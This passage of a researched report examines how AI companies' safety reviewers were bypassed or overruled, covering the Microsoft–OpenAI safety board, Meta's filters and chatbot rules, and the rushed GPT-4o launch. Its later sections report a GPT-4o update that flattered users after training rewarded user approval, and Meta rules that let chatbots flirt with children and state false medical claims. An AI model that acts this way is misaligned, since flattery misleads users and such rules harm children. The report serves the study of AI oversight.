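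The framework also lets Google consider competitors' models when it judges misuse risk. If another public model has similar abilities and weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. This can be true of a single launch, but it also gives executives an argument against reviewers who want to delay a launch. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. The framework covers only significant or severe harm from powerful abilities, so bad diving advice from a chatbot would fall under Google's other reviews.

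According to Google's latest general account, its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products built on the models go through separate expert risk reviews and launch forums. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks. Google describes only the Launch Review forum as having the power to approve new models, and does not say who sits on it or whether an executive can overrule it.

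The forum's existence therefore does not resolve the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 complaint that it is unclear which body can halt a deployment independently of executives. The institute asked Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Its reviewers gave the company a C for its safety framework and a C- for governance and accountability, based on evidence up to 3 June. Google also does not explain, in the framework or its description of the forum, whether a reviewer who opposes a release can tell the people who approve it, or whether a manager may remove the objection first.

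## The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board and early GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve powerful new models before release, whereas Google's reviewers could recommend against releasing Bard but not stop it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. According to insiders, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also misinformed the company's directors about which changes to GPT-4 the safety board had approved, and misinformed a senior executive about whether a later model needed its review.

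### How the joint board worked

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so both companies made launch decisions about the same models. In an October 2023 paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They had jointly defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its deployment in another product. For each review, staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including any work by red teams and outside testers. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

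In the paper, Microsoft did not name the board's members or say how many seats each company had, how the board settled disagreements, or whether executives could overrule a refusal. It described the board's work as review rather than approval, but people at both companies later said that a launch needed the board's approval. The board's consent therefore seems to have been required. Unlike Axon's advisers, the board could hold back a launch by asking for more evidence. Whether it had a veto depends on who sat on it and who could overrule it.

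OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because the model might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers (Warren, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*). Microsoft was free to reject that warning, and it launched the new Bing in February 2023. Microsoft has said that a predecessor of the safety board approved the launch. Either the worried OpenAI staff did not persuade the joint reviewers, or their warning never reached the reviewers.

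### The Bing test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. That June, he told the New York Times (Roose, 2024) that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said someone had told him that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

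Microsoft initially denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with approval. The NZ Herald's copy of the article preserves this denial. After the article came out, Shaw issued a correction: "After more research, we found that Bing did run a small flight", meaning a trial on some of a product's users. The trial mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Shaw added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

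This confirmed the central facts, which Kokotajlo knew only second-hand. His claim that the board did nothing is less certain. The board's later approval is consistent with that claim, but it may have asked for changes first.

The India test bypassed the board rather than overriding it, because nobody had asked for the board's judgement beforehand. The board later approved the test, which it would have had little reason to do if the test had not needed approval. That is better evidence than the rule Microsoft published in 2023, which covered use in other products as well as first releases but may have been different in 2022. Microsoft could argue that a small trial of an unfinished model is not a release, but real users received the model's answers.

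Microsoft's later statements also raise doubts about its records. Its paper for the summit cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the joint review process, but didn't mention that some users had received an early version before that review. Its spokesman then gave a false account about eighteen months after the test and needed further research to correct it. The people answering questions about the missed approval apparently didn't have a record of it available, if Microsoft had kept one.

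### What OpenAI's directors heard

The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors relied largely on Altman to tell them whether the company's safety processes were working.

In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy expert at Georgetown University, later learned that it had approved only one. This account is from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. It is unclear from the summary whether the safety board had refused the other two or had not yet decided. A refusal would be evidence that the safety board sometimes resisted, although Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety protocols rarely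 seemed to slow anything down. Altman may have made an honest mistake, for example by assuming that the safety board had approved everything submitted to it, but the directors would have been equally misinformed.

Hagey also reported that the directors learned Microsoft had skipped the approval in India only when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting with Altman. Hagey based her account on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Many of those insiders had taken sides in the later fight over Altman's job.

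The directors also had little direct knowledge of the model. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes serving on the red team that tested GPT-4 before its release. He took his concerns to a director and learned that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards. A director who had spent an afternoon with GPT-4 would have been better placed to question an executive's summary of its risks, though directors do not need to test every product.

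In a May 2024 interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman more broadly of repeatedly giving the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked. Altman responded that he significantly disagreed with her recollection of events. OpenAI told the employees who criticised it that summer that it was proud of its safety record and that staff could raise concerns through channels such as an anonymous hotline.

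### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review

The third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about it under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a competing company, xAI. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

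In a video deposition shown to the jury, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. The lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. "No," she replied, according to a report from The Verge copied by TechYes (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel and whose account did not match Altman's. She had the model reviewed anyway.

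Murati's testimony conflicts with part of Musk's case. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. If Murati's account is right, the model did get a review, because she did not take Altman's word for it. David Schizer, an expert witness on governance, said a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, but his opinion was conditional on Molo's version being true.

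Murati's answer is strong evidence that the legal department had not said what Altman claimed, but weaker evidence that he lied, since he could have misunderstood a lawyer. She also described her criticism of him as "completely management related". OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) followed the trial). The case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati or the directors.

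Alternatively, GPT-4 Turbo may not have needed a review. Microsoft and OpenAI required one only for models that reached certain unpublished capability thresholds, and a cheaper version of an approved model might have fallen outside the rule. But whoever decides which models the rule covers can keep a product away from the reviewers without openly defying them. This is harder to do if the reviewers make that decision themselves, or at least receive a list of every planned launch.

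### Approval after the launch

Requiring approval before launch protects users because the product stays unavailable while reviewers deliberate. In the India test, users already had the product, so the test could continue for as long as the safety board took no action. To end it, the board would have needed the power to halt a product already in use, which Microsoft did not mention when it described the board.

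Late review can still be useful because reports from real users may reveal faults that a red team missed, and reviewers can use those reports to set conditions for a wider release. Microsoft listed gradual release among its safeguards for Bing's chatbot because it gave engineers time to fix problems before more people used the product. The Indian trial could have served this purpose, but any lessons from it did not prevent Bing from launching widely with the kind of erratic answers that OpenAI had reportedly warned about.

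Approving a test afterwards also gives teams less reason to ask first next time. Even if the test was small and did little harm, it can show them that the approval process is easy to avoid. Neither company has described any penalty for skipping the board. If a team can expect later approval without a penalty, asking beforehand only exposes it to delay or refusal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the trial that the company needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Even if correct, that comparison does not address her point about reliability.

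The directors were supposed to be a second line of defence, but they depended on the chief executive for information about the first. In each of the three disputes, someone discovered the problem through another source. An employee approached a director about India, Toner learned what the safety board had really approved, and Murati asked Kwon what the lawyers had said. If the safety board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they could have compared the approvals with what Altman told them, and such discoveries would have depended less on luck.

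To catch the India test, the directors would have needed a list of every place where the model was running as well as a record of approvals, because Microsoft had not submitted the test for approval. OpenAI could not easily have compiled that list alone, since it developed its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft controlled Bing.

### The safety board and Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work. The disputes over the safety board contributed to this loss of trust. TechCrunch describes the India deployment as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal.

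The GPT-4 Turbo dispute reached the directors more directly. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent other directors a long document about Altman's conduct. Hagey reported that it included Murati's screenshots of the exchange about the legal department. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi calls Hagey's account of the dismissal by far the best-researched. Her account also covers complaints unrelated to safety reviews, such as Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, so no single incident explains his decision.

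OpenAI has disputed that safety was behind the dismissal. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner's 2024 interview by citing a review by an outside law firm, WilmerHale. The firm had concluded that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The first finding is compatible with the former directors' account, since they could have thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release and still have objected to being misinformed about its approvals. The safety board therefore contributed to the dismissal indirectly, by giving the directors a way to check what Altman told them about approvals.

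Neither company appears to have announced what became of the Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, Microsoft still described it as active and expected its process to evolve. When OpenAI described its oversight in February 2025, it cited the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024. Both belong to OpenAI alone, but Microsoft ran the unapproved test in 2022.

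## Meta's beauty filters, chatbot rules and Oversight Board

In 2020 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided to allow Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, against the advice of senior staff who had consulted about twenty outside experts. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and ethics reviewers had approved rules allowing its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta also funds an Oversight Board and has promised to obey its rulings, but these cover individual posts, not product launches.

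### The proposal to ban surgery filters

In 2019 Meta suspended photo and video filters that show a face as it might look after surgery or Botox. Zuckerberg later testified that Meta did so after outside feedback about possible harm to young girls, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reported that the suspension covered effects that makeup could not reproduce.

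The fullest account of what followed is in the *Complaint and Jury Demand* from Massachusetts' 2023 lawsuit against Meta. It quotes internal emails at length, but the state's lawyers chose the quotations.

In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, Meta's vice president of product design, asked the company's leaders to support a lasting ban on the filters. She cited mental health experts' concerns about vulnerable users, especially women and young people. Everyone in the email discussion supported her until another executive, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that he had mentioned the plan to Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters did real harm, and Bosworth thought Zuckerberg might want to review the ban first.

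Stewart sent a one-page summary of the research and consultations. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, wrote that the communications, marketing and policy teams strongly recommended the ban. She rejected the worry that a ban would be paternalistic, because most users of these filters were teenage girls and the filters could encourage body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Vishal Shah, Instagram's vice president of product, also favoured a ban, even though he expected it to reduce usage and product managers usually have the most to lose from such advice.

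### How many experts, and what they concluded

Newton's email mentioned "nearly 20" outside experts and academics. A briefing paper that staff later prepared for Zuckerberg gave the number as 21. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said there were 18. Staff may have consulted more people after Newton sent the email, or the counts may include different groups.

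The complaint summarises the experts' views only as a group. According to the briefing paper, the experts "generally agree that these effects are cause for concern", particularly for women, young people and those with a history of mental health problems. Newton called them "nearly unanimous on the harm", which suggests that at least one was less sure. Lanier said all 18 had raised concerns, according to the Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026).

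The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, made a stronger claim in *Historic Zuckerberg Testimony Exposes The Truth* (2026), asserting that every expert wanted Instagram to ban the filters. The quoted documents establish that Meta's own staff recommended a ban after hearing from the experts, but not that every expert wanted one, since an expert could worry about a filter and still prefer a warning label or an age limit.

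### Zuckerberg's decision and his reasons

Staff scheduled a meeting with Zuckerberg for 2 April 2020 and circulated the briefing paper. He cancelled the meeting, according to a separate complaint by a group of states that Fortune (2023) described. On 1 April he rejected the ban by email and told staff to lift the suspension, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" suggesting they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but wanted to record that she thought it was wrong, given the risks.

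Zuckerberg overrode the advice but did not restore everything as it had been. According to CBS News, he testified in Los Angeles that Meta allowed the filters for the sake of free expression but decided that "we shouldn't create them ourselves or recommend them". The outside advice seems to have influenced the temporary suspension and may also have influenced these limits.

Zuckerberg gave similar reasons at both of Meta's trials in early 2026. In Los Angeles he said he had a "high bar" for blocking tools that let people express themselves and did not think there was enough evidence of harm. In a deposition shown to jurors in New Mexico, he said anecdotal examples had not convinced him there was "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful", according to Fortune (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, likewise described a trade-off between safety and speech in testimony quoted in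 TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Defends Instagram Age Checks at Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*.

Massachusetts calls the "no data" statement false. Whether it was false depends partly on what counts as data. The briefing paper reported expert opinion, and Stewart's summary covered academic research, but the complaint does not state whether any of that research had measured these particular filters' effects. According to California Insider, a study that Facebook commissioned from the University of Chicago suggested that beauty filters harm teenage girls' mental health. Zuckerberg may not have seen that study by April 2020.

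The larger disagreement was about what to do without proof. Stewart and Newton thought a credible warning from specialists was enough to keep the filters off Instagram, while Zuckerberg wanted clear evidence of harm before restricting them. Outside advisers would struggle to meet his standard because Meta holds most of the data and decides which studies to run. He could have kept the filters suspended while Meta ran a study.

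The state also alleges that Meta kept the filters because removing them would reduce the time people spent on Instagram. Shah's email shows that executives had considered usage. Zuckerberg does not give usage as a reason in the emails the complaint quotes, although "demand" could refer to both what users wanted and how much they used the app.

### Whether better data would have helped

Two other disputes from 2020 suggest that stronger evidence might not have been enough. One involved Project Daisy, an experiment in which Meta hid the number of likes on Instagram posts. Massachusetts says in its complaint that the tests reduced harmful social comparison, and in October 2020 researchers recommended adopting the change. Meta instead made it an optional setting. According to a later internal document, fewer than 1% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden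 when that was the default. Meta said publicly that Daisy had been less effective than it hoped. The state says expected revenue loss was one of the real reasons for Meta's decision.

The other dispute was about making teenagers' accounts private by default, which would have limited unwanted contact from adults. School districts suing Meta describe the dispute in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In August 2020 the policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended launching the change immediately. Only the growth team disagreed, predicting that 2.2% fewer teenagers would use the platform daily after five years. Meta did not launch the change that year. In March 2021 it announced a weaker version for new users under 16, and it did not apply private settings to all teenagers until the end of 2024.

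Both accounts come from Meta's opponents in court. If they are accurate, the safety advice had some influence, since Meta eventually adopted part of what its staff wanted, but one objection about growth could outweigh the agreement of five other teams, and teenagers went without the full protection for four years.

### The filters return in court

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case said beauty filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable, and Meta also lost the New Mexico case, which concerned child exploitation (SFist, 2026). Neither verdict settles whether Zuckerberg was right about the filters, because the cases involved many other issues.

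The states' federal case addressed the filters more directly. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) allowed claims about appearance-altering filters to go to trial. The states had enough evidence of harm for a trial but had not yet proved it. The trial opened on 18 August. Eight days later, the parties announced a proposed settlement that would ban cosmetic procedure filters and the display of like counts for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement still needed court approval. Most of its obligations would last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

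Minors would therefore get a protection that Stewart had sought for everyone more than six years earlier. The staff's emails probably helped indirectly, because they gave the states evidence that Meta's leaders had been warned.

### How the chatbot rules passed review

Meta's advisers objected to the beauty filters and were overruled, but they approved chatbot rules that the company later disowned. On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which answers were acceptable from Meta's chatbots, including those on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

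*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the document allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation but not to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay. The document also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* notes that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The people building the chatbots could therefore treat such answers as permitted, although the rules did not instruct chatbots to flirt with children.

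Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been allowed, according to The Decoder. Meta explained that someone had included the passage in error, but Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that this did not excuse the reviewers' approval.

eWeek reported that the document had a whole section on users who describe themselves as children, so its writers had considered children specifically. Reviewers could easily have found the section, although an oversight is possible in such a long document. The public reporting does not show whether the chief ethicist read the section, or whether any reviewer objected before the document was approved.

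The reviewers may also have applied the wrong standard. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. Social media companies have long had to decide which unpleasant posts to tolerate, and a reviewer used to that question might ask whether a chatbot's answer is bad enough to forbid, rather than whether Meta should be giving it to a child at all.

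Global News reported that Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. The questions led to a change that three departments and an ethicist had not brought about. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romantic topics with teenagers. The campaign group EPIC pointed out that Meta changed its limits on sexual conversations with minors only after news coverage.

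### Automating risk reviews

By then Meta was already planning to use fewer human reviewers. For years, its staff had checked whether new features could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misinformation. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and AI would use the answers to assess the risks.

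Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, leave complex ones to people and maintain a separate process for products in the European Union. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* quotes Meta's claim that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. Meta had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, and a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission still required it to review product updates for privacy, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

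According to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*, internal documents showed that Meta was considering AI reviews for more than "low-risk" might suggest, including risks to young people, violent content and misinformation. Current and former employees warned NPR that AI could miss serious risks that a human team would notice.

Meta's defence has some merit. Human review had not stopped the chatbot rules, and human reviewers can get tired or rushed, while an automated check could apply a simple rule about children to every feature. Models have also improved a great deal since May 2025. But even a better model would rely on the product team's description of its own product. If the team leaves out an awkward fact or wrongly calls a feature low-risk, the AI may have no other source to check. Google's plan for self-review had a similar weakness. Automation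 could also remove people like Stewart and Newton, who took their objections to senior executives and left a record of them.

### What the Oversight Board can decide

Meta has given outsiders real power over disputes about content, but only in that area. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, published a charter for an Oversight Board to judge these disputes. Zuckerberg promised that the board's decisions would bind the company "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees with it", as quoted in *Facebook’s ‘Supreme Court’ can overrule Zuckerberg, per new charter*.

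The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or allow particular posts, checking them against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. It can issue a standard ruling after an in-depth review, an expedited ruling in an urgent case, or a summary ruling when Meta has already reversed its decision. All three are binding on Meta, according to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

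The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta can refuse a recommendation but must respond within 60 days, so the board has something like a right to a written answer. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* counted 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta has carried out about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board made between 2020 and 2025.

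That is a high rate for advice that Meta is free to reject. But it is a poor measure of the board's influence, because a small clarification counts as much as a major policy change, and Meta may have planned some of the changes anyway.

The board's funding gives it more protection than Axon's ethics board had, whose members the company paid directly. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust and cannot take the money back. The trust owns the company that employs the board's support staff, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. In 2024, Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added enough to keep the board running through 2028, according to Quartz (2026). MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the addition at $13 million.

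The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the board for one unwelcome ruling, but Meta can still let the funding run out. Before the 2026 announcement, Meta had considered ending its funding and abandoning the board, according to a Platformer report cited by Social Media Today.

### Why the board has no power over launches

The immediate reason is that the Oversight Board's charter gives it no role in approving products. Under the charter, the Board's purpose is to protect free expression by ruling on important pieces of content and advising on content policies.

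Meta also had good reasons to keep disputes over posts separate from launch decisions. A dispute over a post concerns a decision the company has already made, and the board can compare that decision with published rules. Judging a launch means using internal research to predict harm, often before anyone has used the product. To do that, the board would need engineers, psychologists and much more access to Meta's data.

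The cost to Meta is probably at least as important. Restoring or removing a post costs the company almost nothing, but a binding ruling against a filter or chatbot could reduce usage and revenue. An independent ruling on a post can also spare executives some of the blame for a controversial choice. Zuckerberg agreed to be overruled on posts but kept the final say over products.

Even with power over launches, the Oversight Board might not have banned the filters, since its purpose is to protect expression and Zuckerberg defended them on those grounds. It might still have improved the decision. Stewart was proposing a change to Meta's policy on filters, and Meta can ask the board for an advisory opinion on policy questions. The board was not yet hearing cases in April 2020. If it had been, Meta could have asked for an opinion and would have had to respond publicly. Instead, the dispute emerged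 from lawsuits three years later.

The experts Meta consulted about the filters had no such right to a public answer. Meta consulted them on a single question, so they also had no continuing role, unlike the members of OpenAI's wellbeing council.

Under the proposed settlement with the states, Meta and a committee of attorneys general would choose an independent auditor, who would have access to staff, raw data and internal documents and could report concerns directly to the committee, according to Tech Policy Press. Courts could enforce the settlement's terms. The auditor would check whether Meta was keeping its promises in the settlement, but the job would not include approving new products.

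## GPT-4o: testers' warnings against user metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an update to its GPT-4o model that trial users liked but expert testers felt was off. Zuckerberg had faced a similar choice over surgery filters on Instagram, which he allowed because he had seen no data showing harm. OpenAI launched the update, saw within days that it flattered people excessively, and withdrew it. The company has since admitted that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. A year earlier, staff had complained that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of the original GPT-4o to meet a fixed launch date.

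### The May 2024 launch

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, which handles text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024. Insiders quoted in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) said the company chose that date to upstage Google's developer conference the next day. OpenAI denies this and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

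The GPT-4o launch was the first big test of an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under that version, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place.

In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that staff had squeezed these tests into a week despite employees' complaints. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The safety teams pleaded with Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them,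 but this time she said the date could not change.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a milder account. He agreed that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had rehearsed them and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. In April, he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

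The fallback plan gave the testers some influence over which version customers got, but not over the launch date. It relied on the tests finding any problem in time. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that staff had not completed or verified all of the tests by launch day, and that the safety team had made only a preliminary judgement that the model was safe.

In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026), the plaintiff's lawyers allege that Altman personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. The two news reports support the one-week figure but do not mention a months-long plan, and they describe Murati, not Altman, refusing more time.

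### What the system card said about the tests

OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for everything else. OpenAI tested persuasion through text by comparing how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's political opinions with how much professional writers' articles did. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

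According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the persuasion risk might be high. If so, OpenAI had broken its own rules by releasing the model. The company blamed a methodological flaw in the later tests and said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. Such a flaw could explain the finding, but widespread use is weak evidence of safety because people may not notice or report that a chatbot has persuaded them.

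Some of the outside testing came too late to affect the May decision. METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version. More than 100 outside red teamers worked from early March until late June, but much of their work was on the new voice feature, which OpenAI had held back.

The card also reports that some early testers seemed to form a bond with the model. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI promised to study emotional reliance further. The framework did not rate this risk, so evidence of it could not trigger the rule against release.

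Such disputes continued after OpenAI promised more time. In September 2024 the company released o1, a model designed for multi-step reasoning. Many teams that reported to Murati had objected to the release, according to Kahn and colleagues' source. Some staff thought the model was not safe enough. Two members of the board's safety committee said that o1 had shown the company's "rigorous evaluations".

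### What changed in training

The April 2025 update was meant partly to improve GPT-4o's default personality. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the expert testers. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is much more detailed.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, so the weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

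The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a poor business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Over many conversations, equal weighting teaches the model to flatter.

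OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the answers that users preferred in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Engineers kept relying on the signals because GPT-4o was so popular. One person who had worked on the model described the effect on daily use as a "'wow' bump".

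### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI's review had four parts. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and also covered its personality. Safety evaluations looked mostly at what a malicious user could do with the model and how it answered on high-stakes topics such as suicide. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. In what the company called "vibe checks", experienced staff talked with the model at length and judged how it felt.

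The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the update. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers had made many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

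The vibe check went less well. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, during hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which ran the check. A member of the team told them HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

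The two accounts differ on whether the testers identified the fault or only sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal test results. But if the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI's phrase "subjective flags" understates what the team told the company.

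Whoever approved the launch knew about the testers' doubts. OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold the update because of them but launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". With Google's Bard, by contrast, the reviewers' recommendation may never have reached the senior leaders. It is unclear whether OpenAI's testers advised against launching or only described a problem, so the launch may not have overridden their advice. OpenAI has not named the person who approved it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update.

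### Why the metrics won

OpenAI had some reason to trust the user metrics. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. It noted that odd behaviour is common in new models and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. A company that stopped every launch that made a tester uneasy would release very little. The Model Behavior team had also helped create ChatGPT's earlier personality, so it might have disliked a change that users would welcome.

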